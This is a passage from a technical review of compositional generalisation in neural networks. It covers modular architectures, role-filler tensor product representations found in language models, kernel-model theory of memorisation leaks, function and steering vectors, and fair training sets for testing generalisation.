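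Chang and colleagues wanted to avoid both having one module per problem and having a single module for all problems. The first reuses nothing, and in the second, learning one problem can worsen performance on another. They told only the controller which language the answer should be in, so the modules could only make local progress, which is useful in many problems.

The system trained on 46,200 expressions of two to five numbers, covering 20 of the 25 pairs of languages. The test used the other five pairs and expressions of up to ten numbers. The modular system did much better than a recurrent network, which failed on ten numbers even with ten times as much data. The modular system's generalisation became apparent only about a million training iterations after the last training data was added.

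The designers had also partly determined what each module would learn, since a module that reads exactly three symbols and writes one can hardly learn anything except a step of arithmetic.

### Searching for the structure while training

Alet, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2018), in *Modular meta-learning*, tackled tasks whose inputs give no clue to the structure, such as predicting where an object will go when a robot pushes it. Their method starts with about ten untrained modules and a random structure for each training task, such as "module 3, then module 7". It then alternates between two steps:

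1. Propose a small change to each task's structure, such as swapping module 7 for module 2. Keep the change if it lowers the error. If it raises the error, keep it anyway with probability e^(−increase/T), where T is a "temperature".
2. Hold the structures fixed and adjust the weights of the modules to lower the error.

The temperature starts high and falls. When T is 2, the search accepts about 61% of changes that raise the error by 1, and when T is 0.2 it accepts less than 1% of them. Early on, each module is therefore used in many tasks and stays general. Later the structures change less and the modules specialise. Alet and colleagues found that choosing the best structure at every stage, as the system with the doubling task did, leads to bad solutions that further training can't fix.

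For a new task, the method keeps the modules unchanged and searches only for a structure that connects them, so it needs few examples. It predicted the results of pushes and the next frame of recorded human movements better than single networks with about ten times as many weights as its modules combined.

### Recovering the true modules

A modular system can predict well even if its modules don't match the actual parts of the problem, and with real data nobody knows what those parts are. In *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) therefore generated the data with a "teacher" network whose modules they knew, and asked when a "student" network would recover them.

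Each teacher module is a table of weights Θ. A task mixes the modules in amounts z₁, z₂ and so on, which gives the network its weights:

W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M.

The student has the same design. It sees inputs and correct outputs for each task but not the amounts, which it has to infer. Schug and colleagues proved that a student that fits the training tasks perfectly will also solve every other mixture of the modules, given some technical assumptions and three main conditions:

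- Every module appears in at least one training task.
- Shared modules link the training tasks together, directly or through other tasks.
- The student has no more modules or hidden units than the teacher.

The least obvious condition is that the training tasks must link the modules. Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. The student has seen every module, but it will probably fail on a task that combines 1 with 6, because no training task links the first three modules to the last three.

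A network with two hidden units shows why. Each unit passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and the network's output is the sum of the two. If modules 1 and 6 both have the weights (1, −1), either one alone returns the input without its sign, so 3 and −3 both give 3. Adding the modules gives the weights (2, −2), which return twice that value. If the student has stored modules 4, 5 and 6 with the two hidden units swapped, module 6 becomes (−1, 1). It still works alone and with modules 4 and 5, but adding it to module 1 gives (0, 0), so the output is always zero. The mismatch didn't show up in training because no task combined modules from both groups. Adding one more kind of task, which combines modules 3 and 4, forces the student to use a consistent order.

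Three linking tasks for each pair of neighbouring modules are enough, provided the student has unlimited examples of each. That makes 57 tasks for 20 modules, compared with over a million ways of choosing which modules to include.

Even then, each student module may not match a single teacher module. The student might have learned "module 1 plus module 2" and "module 1 minus module 2", from which it can rebuild both. That is enough to solve new tasks, but someone who inspects one student module may not recognise any of the teacher's modules in it.

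Schug and colleagues then trained networks on limited data, and the failures followed the theory. When each training task used just one module, the students generalised poorly to combinations, even though training had covered every module. A little spare capacity made training easier, but a lot of it hurt, because a student with enough spare modules can use a separate one for each task. The theory does not explain why accuracy also fell when test tasks combined more modules than any training task had. The theorem covers only students that fit perfectly, and training is not guaranteed to achieve a perfect fit.

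Language models similarly need to practise parts in combination. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used rewards for correct answers to train models on chains of string operations, leaving out one operation. Extra practice on that operation alone didn't close the resulting performance gap, but practice on chains containing it did.

Labelling each task can also encourage memorisation. In *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026), one network takes a few solved examples of a puzzle and generates the weights of a small specialist network for solving more puzzles of that type. Adding a label for the puzzle type improved results on familiar types but worsened transfer to unseen ones.

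### Robot movements and worked examples

Finding modules is easier when the data show each step directly. A recorded robot movement gives the position and velocity at every moment, so a system can learn pieces of movement before it knows what new tasks will need them. Freitag, Combrink and Figueroa (2026), in *Zero-Shot Generalization from Motion Demonstrations to New Tasks*, use this to connect demonstrations of separate tasks:

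1. Fit several pieces to each demonstration. A piece covers a region of space and has a simple rule for the direction and speed of movement there.
2. Make each piece a node in a graph. Connect piece A to piece B only if their regions overlap enough and A moves at least partly towards B.
3. Give each connection a cost that rises with distance and with the change of direction. In the simplest version, a piece 10 cm straight ahead costs 10, and one 10 cm away at an angle of 60 degrees costs 20.
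4. Add the new start and goal, and find the cheapest path.

The robot can then follow the pieces in order, which Freitag and colleagues call chaining. In one example, they showed a robot three movements and obtained two others that nobody had demonstrated.

They also prove that a chain always ends at the goal if the movements stay bounded, every hand-over happens within a finite time, and the last piece leads to the goal from anywhere. The proof relies mainly on the last condition, since the final piece alone would reach the goal. The earlier pieces determine the route, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the route is safe. Safety depends on how much overlap the designer requires in step 2. If the threshold is too low, the robot may cross regions that no demonstration covered, and if it is too high, the graph becomes disconnected and no path exists.

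Lee, MacLellan and Weitekamp (2026), in *Structure-Mapping-Guided Self-Explanation for Learning Mathematical Procedures*, studied learning from data that show the result of a step but not the procedure behind it. When 5² + 12² becomes 25 + 144, a learner has to work out where 25 came from, which could be 5², 5 × 5 or (−5)². Their system lines up the two expressions, matches 25 to 5², and first tries the numbers and operations nearest to that place. From the single step that turns the derivative of 4x⁶ into 24x⁵, it can infer that 24 is 4 × 6 and 5 is 6 − 1, which gives the general rule for differentiating a power.

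The system found the intended explanation first for 104 of 120 such changes, while a search in random order did so for a median of 32. It also tested about 94% fewer calculations. Lee and colleagues then took 16 kinds of step and applied the best explanation of a single example to two new instances of each, getting the right result on 28 of the 32. A second example removed the remaining ambiguity. For instance, an exponent that changes from 2 to 1 fits both "subtract one" and "divide by two", but one that changes from 6 to 5 fits only "subtract one". The procedures chosen using both examples were right on the last instance of all 16 kinds.

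In these tests, Lee and colleagues told the system which number played which role, such as coefficient or exponent. They distinguish learning *how* to compute something from learning *where* its inputs are and *when* to apply it. The score of 28 out of 32 measures only the *how*, because the system didn't have to find the inputs or choose when to apply the computation. Every change in the tests also needed just one arithmetic operation on two numbers.

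### Limiting what each module can read

Chang and colleagues hid the target language from their modules. Other researchers have tested this kind of restriction more directly. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), a network had to learn functions that process two inputs separately, add the results and transform the sum. When each input had its own channel, the network learned the component functions and gave good answers far outside its training range.

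*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) tested the idea on language models. Each system has four modules in a row. The first reads a starting number, and each of the others reads an instruction in English, such as one to multiply by 5 and add 6. Results wrap round at 17, so 17 becomes 0 and 18 becomes 1. The modules pass messages of two rows of 896 numbers, and training rewards only the final answer. All four use the same small language model with the same trainable add-on, so the system learns one procedure, carrying out an instruction on the number that arrives, and reuses it at each position.

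One test program applies 5x + 6 twice and then 3x + 12, all modulo 17. Starting from 2, the correct values are 16, 1 and 15. The three operations together are equivalent to 7x + 1, so a system could memorise that function instead of carrying out each step. Marincat therefore tested only on programs whose overall effect matched nothing in the training set.

With masking, each module could read only the question, its own instruction and the incoming message. Without masking, every module could read all the instructions. For each masked system, Marincat trained an unmasked twin with the same starting weights and the same examples in the same order. In some systems, labels also marked which instruction belonged to the module. There were 12 systems of each kind:

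| What each module could read | Median, two steps | Median, three steps | Systems with at least 70% on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own instruction only | 100% | 100% | 12 |
| Own instruction only, labelled | 100% | 100% | 12 |
| All instructions | 12% | 8% | 0 |
| All instructions, labelled | 15% | 14% | 0 |
| Own instruction, with filler text in place of the others | 94% | 95% | 7 |

Guessing would give 6%. In the labelled systems, the median advantage of a masked system over its unmasked counterpart was 0.846 on two-step programs and 0.859 on three-step programs, and the masked system did much better in all 12 pairs.

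The experiment does not establish the cause, because masking both hides the other instructions and identifies each module's own. The labels were meant to separate these explanations by identifying each unmasked module's instruction, but none of the unmasked systems learned to use them. Each instruction always stood in the same position, so the labels may have been redundant during training. The filler text kept other instructions away without blocking attention, but it worked for only seven of the twelve systems, and four of the other five failed to learn even the training programs.

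The study is also small. It used one model with half a billion parameters and one set of 12 operations on 17 numbers. The designer had fixed the number of modules, their order and the instruction each would receive. Marincat had planned not to look at any results until all 60 systems had finished training, but evaluated each one as it finished. The earlier study, *What You Can't See Is What You Learn*, found smaller gains on a different set of operations, with medians of 0.765 and 0.605 and a clear advantage in nine of ten pairs.

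### Wrong jobs and mismatched messages

In most of the 24 unmasked systems, modules specialised in the wrong thing. Fifteen systems fitted the training programs but got less than 20% right on both kinds of new program, because they had learned each program as a whole. Another six got at least 40% right on three-step programs but did worse on two-step ones. A system that carries out the steps in order should not do this, because a two-step program is the same process with a last module that only passes the number on.

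Marincat also applied the substitution test to the messages. In 18 masked systems, replacing a message with another run's message for the same number never changed the answer. Replacing it with a message for a number three higher always changed the answer as arithmetic predicts. In a sample of six unmasked systems, the answer stayed the same after a same-number swap only about 45% of the time, even though the test used only cases the systems had originally got right. Their messages evidently carried more than the number, or something else entirely.

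Modules can also do the right job and still not fit together. Marincat exchanged messages between 12 masked systems and their unmasked twins. In 11 of the pairs, messages did not work acceptably in both directions at any point in the chain. Every message had the same format, so a string diagram would allow the connection, but the two systems had developed different codes for the same numbers. The swapped hidden units in the six-module example cause the same kind of failure inside a single network. Andreas and colleagues avoided much of this problem by making their modules exchange heat maps, because the layout of the image partly fixes what a heat map means.

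Separate modules aren't strictly necessary for composition. One unmasked system in Marincat's earlier study got 84% of the unseen three-step programs right. It needed its messages, but replacing one with a message for the same number from another run didn't work, so its parts weren't interchangeable. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) reports that undivided networks can also learn to compose as they grow, and any modules they contain have to be found by looking inside the network.

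## Compositional representations inside a single network

A network that is not divided into modules can still represent the parts of a problem separately in its vectors, the lists of numbers that encode information inside it. A representation is compositional if one fixed rule builds the vector for every whole from the vectors for its parts. The rule may simply add the part vectors, or it may also encode each part's place in the whole.

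### Directions and roles

Suppose a network encodes pictures of coloured shapes. Red is (1, 0), blue is (−1, 0), a circle is (0, 1), a square is (0, −1), and the vector for a picture is the sum of the vectors for its colour and shape. A red circle is then (1, 1) and a blue circle is (−1, 1). Researchers call such a representation disentangled because each factor has its own direction, so the first number gives the colour whatever the shape is.

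Plain addition fails when the arrangement of the parts matters. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that adding word vectors would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same encoding. The network needs some way to bind each word to its position, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem. In the late 1980s, Paul Smolensky, one of McCoy's co-authors, proposed the tensor product representation as a solution. It describes a structure as fillers (the elements) in roles (their positions), and gives every filler and every role its own vector.

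Let cats be (1, 2), dogs (3, 1), the subject role (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). To bind a word to a role, multiply every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector, and arrange the products in a grid with one row for each number of the word. To encode a sentence, add the grids. Leaving out the verb, which would need a role of its own, the two sentences come out like this:

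| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats as subject | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| dogs as object | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| **cats chase dogs** | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| dogs as subject | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| cats as object | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| **dogs chase cats** | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

The sums differ, so the encoding distinguishes who chases whom. Each number in the grid for "cats chase dogs" combines both nouns, but we can recover each noun's vector using the role vectors. For cats, we multiply each row by the subject role entry by entry, add the products, and divide by 2, the role's squared length. The first row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which together form the vector for cats, (1, 2). The same calculation with the object role gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs. This simple method works because the two role vectors are perpendicular, but exact recovery is possible whenever no role vector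 is a linear combination of the others.

Role-filler binding is systematic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. With 80 nouns and two roles, a network needs 82 vectors, one for each noun and role. A network that stored "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as unrelated items would need 160, and learning one would not help it learn the other. Each bound word is also one of the terms summed to form the whole representation, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that connectionist representations have no constituents.

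### Finding roles in trained networks

McCoy and colleagues suspected that ordinary networks arrive at tensor products without anyone designing them in. To test this, they tried to replace a network's own encoding with a formula:

1. Take a trained network and record the vector it produces for each input.
2. Choose the fillers and roles. For the list Q M Z, the fillers are the three letters and the roles might be first, second and third.
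3. Fit the filler vectors, the role vectors and a final transformation, so that W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b comes as close as possible to the recorded vectors. Here ⊗ is the multiplication in the table above, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the grid into a vector of the right length.
4. Feed the formula's vectors into the rest of the network in place of its own, and count how often the output is still right.

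The formula is strict, so the attempt can easily fail. For example, if the roles are left-to-right positions, the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z.

The first networks copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. McCoy and colleagues trained four designs on each task: a feed-forward network, a recurrent network, a Transformer, and a Transformer that had to compress the list into one vector. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the formula preserved the correct output for an average of 97.3% of lists in the worst of the 12 combinations of task and design, and for more than 99% in the others. When every letter had the same role, the formula did poorly, as expected, since order matters in these tasks. It did well on networks that sorted the letters alphabetically, for which the original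 order is irrelevant. More roles didn't guarantee a better fit, as a scheme that defined a letter's role by its two neighbours had 729 roles and did worse than the both-ends scheme, which had 21.

They then examined the vectors that seven language models produce for the full stop at the end of a sentence. A separately trained network can often reconstruct the whole sentence from this vector. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the roles subject, verb and object gave a perfect result. For sentences with more varied grammar, word positions counted from both ends of the sentence worked better than grammatical roles, which suggests that the vector mainly encodes word order.

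The most demanding test used GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short pieces of code and three kinds of grammatical rewriting. This time the formula replaced the model's vectors for every word or symbol of the problem, at every layer. On each task, the model's average accuracy with these vectors stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its normal accuracy. The successful roles were specific to the task. In the code problems, for example, one was "second letter in the list assigned to the variable x".

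McCoy and colleagues wrote the rules that assign these roles, so the experiment shows how the model arranges parts that people had already identified. They don't claim to know how the model builds its vectors or what later layers do with them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) uses functors to define a higher standard. Under this definition, a faithful explanation must be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component of the model does, and therefore how the whole model behaves. McCoy and colleagues explain the vectors in this way, but not the operations on them.

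The experimenters checked that the model uses this structure. If a representation is a sum of bound parts, subtracting one part and adding another should change the answer accordingly. In the expression −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the part for 3 with the part for 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved a word. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the experimenters unbound "polite" from the object and bound it to the subject, and the model continued as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. Editing only the affected word's vector was usually enough to change its identity but often failed to change its position, so GPT-OSS seems to spread information about structure over many words.

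McCoy and colleagues think the remaining 10% matters. In their view, networks only approximate a system of symbols, which puts them between the two options in Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. Their best evidence comes from the full stops in the more varied sentences, where the network that reconstructed sentences from the middle layer of GPT-OSS got 71% exactly right from the model's own vectors but 96% from the formula's vectors. The reconstructing network had learned to rely on the tensor product structure, which was cleaner in the formula's vectors than in the model's.

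### Why good representations may not generalise

A network that binds fillers to roles should be able to handle the word "hedgehog" in Kim and Linzen's test, where it appears only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. Their networks often got it wrong. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional representations only for the combinations it has seen in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that stores one vector for each word in a lookup table. In word2vec, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near the vector for "queen". But if "queen" had been missing from the training text, its vector would not have moved to the right place, because a table entry changes only when its own word occurs.

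This is a thought experiment, and modern networks are more than lookup tables. In one test, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without some pairs, such as the letter C in third place, and then applied it to inputs that contained them. It did much better than guessing for every network except the interleaving Transformer and GPT-OSS on arithmetic, so the vectors for different pairs follow a general pattern. But the networks had trained on the missing pairs. The test shows that their encodings of familiar combinations are regular, but not whether a network would extend that regularity to a combination it had never seen, which is where the gap might lie.

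A different possibility is that the information is present but the model doesn't use it. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested 12 language models on inferences such as whether a red car is a red vehicle (yes) and whether a small elephant is a small animal (no). Across models and layers, the right answers could be predicted from the internal vectors with better than chance accuracy, but the models' actual answers were erratic. On one test set, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 78 out of 100, while a version further trained to follow instructions scored 18. Dhar and colleagues note that they found no causal link between the internal information and the answers. Unlike McCoy and colleagues, they only read information out of the vectors and didn't edit them.

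### What a learner can do with compositional representations

In real networks, it is hard to tell bad representations from bad use of good ones. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) avoids this problem by assuming that the representations are compositional and proving what follows. It studies kernel models, which keep their representation fixed and learn only how much weight each feature gets in the answer. Very wide neural networks behave roughly like kernel models. The paper also assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as it is to a blue circle.

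Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that such a model can only add up values, one for each component and each combination of components that occurred in training. With two components z₁ and z₂, its answer to a training input is

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

The last term is specific to one pair, so it lets the model fit any training data. A pair that never occurred in training has no such term, so the model's answer for it is just f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

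Suppose that training shows f(0, 0) = 0, f(0, 1) = 1 and f(1, 0) = 1, and that the model fits these examples without any pair terms. Then

f(1, 1) = f₁(1) + f₂(1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

This is right if the task is addition but wrong if it is exclusive-or, which returns 1 only when exactly one input is 1 and so gives 0 here. The three examples fit both tasks.

The same restriction rules out some basic reasoning. Suppose that A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model has to judge whether two items belong together when it hasn't seen that pair. Its score, which has the form f₁ + f₂, would have to be high for (A, C) and (D, F) and low for (A, F) and (D, C). This is impossible, because the first two scores and the last two have the same total, f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(C) + f₂(F). The model can still handle a ranking, because it can give each item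 a number and subtract one number from the other.

### Memorisation leak and shortcut bias

Pair terms cause errors even in tasks that the model could solve by adding. Among the solutions that fit the training data, kernel models under standard training find the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which spreads weight over every available feature. Suppose, in the example above, that the representation encodes each pair as strongly as each component. The model then assigns 1/7 to each 0, 3/7 to each 1, 3/7 to each of the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), and −2/7 to the pair (0, 0). This fits the training data perfectly. For example, (0, 1) gets 1/7 + 3/7 + 3/7 = 1. But the new pair (1, 1) gets only 3/7 + 3/7 ≈ 0.86 instead of 2.

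Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. For a family of addition tasks whose values average zero, they prove that the model's answer to an unseen pair is the correct sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here p is the number of values that training pairs with every other value, and S is the relative strength with which the representation encodes each component. When S is 1/2, the representation doesn't encode pairs and m is 1. When S is 0.4 and p is 1, m is 0.67, so 2 + 3 comes out as about 3.3. Raising p to 4 raises m to 0.89. Pair encoding also tends to grow with depth. In the limit of depth, a network with random weights encodes only whole combinations and amounts to a lookup table.

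The other failure, shortcut bias, appeared in a task with a context and two features. The first feature decides the category in context 1, and the second decides it in context 2. A model can solve this by adding values it learns for each pairing of a context with a feature. In the hardest version, training left out every case where the first feature pointed to category 2 and the second to category 1. This left two thirds of the context 1 cases in category 1 and two thirds of the context 2 cases in category 2. Some models therefore learned to guess from the context and memorised the exceptions. That guess is wrong for every missing case, and each model got either all of the missing cases right or none. When fewer cases were missing, the context predicted only 9/16 of the training answers, and many more models learned the rule.

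Real networks adjust their representations as they learn, so Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained three image networks in the usual way. A convolutional network was trained on handwritten digits joined into one image, while a deeper convolutional network and a vision Transformer were trained on small photographs joined in the same way. In the addition task, the answers to new combinations were roughly proportional to the correct sums but too small, as the theory predicts. The shortfall was smaller when training covered more values, and it was also smaller when the digits were further apart, which made the convolutional network encode them more separately. In the context task, the networks did better than chance when a few combinations were missing from training and worse than chance when the whole block was missing.

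The results don't fully match the theory. In one setting, with four fully paired values, the shrinkage was greater for sums outside the training range than for sums within it, though under the theory the range shouldn't matter. The tests also didn't include language models or inputs of varying length. A different kind of learner might escape the restriction, and Lippl and Stachenfeld present their theory partly as a way to find tasks that could demonstrate this.

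### Knowing how the parts combine

A designer who knows how the parts combine can remove the ambiguity between addition and exclusive-or. If the answer is f₁ + f₂ but results wrap round at 2, so that 2 becomes 0, the same three examples give f(1, 1) = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which wraps round to 0, as exclusive-or requires.

Research on identifiability studies when the training data and a known way of combining the parts determine the answers for all other combinations. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, treat compositionality as a property of the process that generated the data. They derive sufficient conditions for compositional generalisation that concern only the network's design and the range of cases the training data cover. Coverage matters even in very small examples. If training shows only f(0, 0) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 2, an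 additive rule implies that f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) add up to 2 but doesn't determine either value. They could be 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. Schug and colleagues' theorem about modules gives the same kind of guarantee for a student network that shares the teacher's way of mixing modules.

Wiedemer and colleagues describe their conditions as mild. Lippl and Stachenfeld agree that fixing how a network combines parts can guarantee generalisation, but consider such networks extremely limited in what they can learn. A network that can only add one value per component can't fit exclusive-or, even if it is trained on all four cases. The guarantee is therefore useful when the designer is confident about the combining function.

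### Disentangled factors are not enough

Much of the work on compositional representations has tried to disentangle them, on the theory that a network with separate directions for colour and shape will recombine them freely. In 2021, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues tested this on synthetic pictures of simple shapes, using three classes of variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. According to *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022), disentangling made the networks easier to interpret and helped them learn some further tasks from fewer examples, but it didn't improve generalisation. Montero and colleagues considered disentangled representations necessary but not sufficient for generalisation.

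*Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) describes a second study that held out combinations at random instead of choosing them by hand. Across the two studies, disentanglement was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with compositional generalisation. Both tested only variational autoencoders that represent each factor with a single number. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) recounts later work by Montero and colleagues, which found that even networks that disentangled well failed on new combinations when the factors interacted. To address this, the paper builds role-filler binding into the network.

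Other studies have found that disentangling helps in some settings, and *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) calls the relationship an open debate. The kernel theory offers a reason for the disagreement. In the context task, small changes in depth or unit type decided whether a network learned the rule or the shortcut from the same well-separated inputs, so experimenters who made different minor choices could easily have reached opposite conclusions.

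### Procedures as vectors

The representations discussed so far encode inputs. A language model also has to encode what to do with them, and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single vector can do this. If a prompt lists pairs such as "old: young" and "big: small" and ends with "fast:", a model usually answers with the opposite of "fast". To find where the model encodes the task, Todd and colleagues scrambled the answers in the examples so that the model could no longer work it out. They then restored the usual output of one attention head at a time (each layer has many heads, which operate separately) and measured how much this recovered the right answer. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, they picked the ten most influential of the 448 heads and added up their average outputs for each task. The sum is the task's function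 vector.

Adding the function vector to the model's internal state makes the model carry out the task without any examples. Todd and colleagues tested this on six tasks, using inputs that the model could handle when given ten examples. Without examples, GPT-J got 5.5% of these inputs right, compared with 57.5% when the vector was added, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 went from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vectors also work in ordinary text. With the country-to-capital vector, GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with Amsterdam instead of tulips and windmills. The effect disappears if the vector is added at a late layer, which suggests that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow and doesn't contain the answer.

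Todd and colleagues also tried to build vectors for combined tasks by arithmetic. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item, another is to copy the last, and a third is to name the capital of the first. To get a vector for the capital of the last country, they calculated

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy.

The table shows the accuracy of GPT-J on several such tasks:

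| Task, applied to the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector taken from the task itself | Vector built by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Name the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Put into the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Give the opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The constructed vector did better on capitals than ten worked examples, but worse on French than the vector taken from the task itself. Todd and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic may work because the network uses separate mechanisms to select a word and to transform it, each of which can respond to its own part of the vector.

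This is a limited kind of composition, because it replaces "first" with "last" in an otherwise unchanged procedure. Doing one procedure after another is harder to express as a sum, since addition ignores order. Reverse-then-drop and drop-then-reverse are different procedures, but reverse + drop and drop + reverse are the same vector. A map from procedures to vectors can turn composition into addition, but only by losing the order of the steps.

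The same limit applies to steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's state to change its style or behaviour. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) notes that summing them gives the same result in any order. Summing can also distort the vectors' effects. *ORBIT* (2026) compared vectors for different tones in one layer and found that "concise" and "expert" pointed partly in opposite directions (cosine −0.45), while "casual" and "empathetic" overlapped (cosine 0.46). If all the vectors have length 1, the first pair partly cancels, giving a sum of length 1.05, while the second gives a sum of length 1.71, which is too strong. Perpendicular vectors would avoid both problems, for the same reason that perpendicular roles made the cats and dogs easy to separate.

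Some procedures may not fit into one vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses task vectors, close relatives of function vectors, in a simplified Transformer and concludes that inserting one can only produce a rank-one map, which sends every input to a multiple of the same vector. If such a map takes x to y and y back to x, then y can only be x or −x. Turning "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot" would therefore be impossible with one task vector. The paper also finds this weakness in language models, where a task vector for converting letters to upper case could get the model to produce the right letter without reliably getting the case right. The limit isn't absolute in real models, though, since Todd and colleagues' vector for opposites worked on 48% of test words in GPT-J.

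Language tasks that depend on structure are also difficult. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted vectors for finding the negative word in a sentence like "I do not call customer service often" and vectors for finding the words it negates. On sentences that the models could handle with ten examples, the best vectors for finding the negative word worked 80–90% of the time. Vectors for finding the negated words worked between 0% and 50% of the time, depending on the model and the format of the answer. They tested only two fairly small models, and the lower success rates may come partly from answers that are several words long.

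*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (Lee and Vijayan, 2026) reported that models can gather evidence in subspaces, which are limited sets of directions, and that simple algebra within these subspaces is enough to solve tasks specified by examples. If so, adding two procedures should work best when they use different subspaces, as selecting a word and transforming it perhaps do.

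To apply procedures in order, a network has to compute the result of one and pass it to the next. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for this inside language models on two-step tasks, such as going from a word to its opposite and then to the Spanish for that. At each layer, they translated the model's internal state into the words it was closest to. When the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 produced the right Spanish word, the English opposite had typically appeared in an earlier layer. When the task was to go from a film to its director and then to the director's year of birth, the model could give the right year with no trace of the director. The presence of the intermediate step was only weakly related to accuracy.

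The geometry of the vocabulary did predict whether a model would skip the intermediate step. On some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the representation of the input gives roughly the representation of the final answer, and on those tasks the model tended to skip the step. This accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks. Vector addition seems to replace composition here. A model that goes straight from a film to its director's year of birth gets no benefit from having learned when the director was born. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that models often fail on the combined task even when they can do each step separately.

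## What the training examples must cover

A model that goes straight from a film to its director's year of birth can answer every training question correctly without learning to identify the director and then find the year. Training examples often allow shortcuts like this, and sometimes they don't determine the answers to new questions.

Suppose a learner practises all twelve two-step recipes for lists and gets every answer right. It uses one fixed procedure for each word, as a functor does, but each of its four procedures also flips the sign of its result, so its *double* turns [1, 2] into [−2, −4]. The two flips cancel in a two-step recipe, but one remains in a three-step recipe. Reverse–double–sum turns [1, 2, 3] into −12 instead of 12, and the other 35 three-step recipes also give results with the wrong sign.

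All 36 recipes lie in the compositional closure of the twelve, so this learner fails Duneau's definition. But its procedures fit the training examples exactly as well as the right ones do, and the right ones are favoured only by being simpler. Before attributing a failed test to the learner, we need to know whether the training examples determined the answer.

### Fair tests

*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) calls a training set fair if a simple learner could master the task from it. This learner knows how each input breaks down into parts, and during training it sees the correct result of every intermediate step. It stores these results in a lookup table for each operation. It can't guess, so it succeeds only if training showed each operation with every input that the operation will receive.

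Their illustration uses sentences of the form "*p* implies *u*(*q*)". Here *p* and *q* are true or false, and *u* is either *not* or an operation, called *keep* here, that changes nothing. There are eight such sentences, and four of them are enough:

| Training sentence | Entry for *not* or *keep* | Entry for *implies* |
|---|---|---|
| true implies keep(false) | keep: false → false | true, false → false |
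| true implies not(false) | not: false → true | true, true → true |
| false implies not(true) | not: true → false | false, false → true |
| false implies keep(true) | keep: true → true | false, true → true |

To evaluate "true implies not(true)", the learner looks up not(true), which is false, and then "true implies false", which is also false. If training had never included not(true), no learner could have known whether *not* was negation or an operation that always returns true.

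Geiger and colleagues then built a much larger fair task, with over 10²⁶ possible sentence pairs, in which a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Standard networks did poorly. Only networks designed to process the two sentences jointly did well, and even they made mistakes. The training data were provably sufficient, so these failures were due to the networks.

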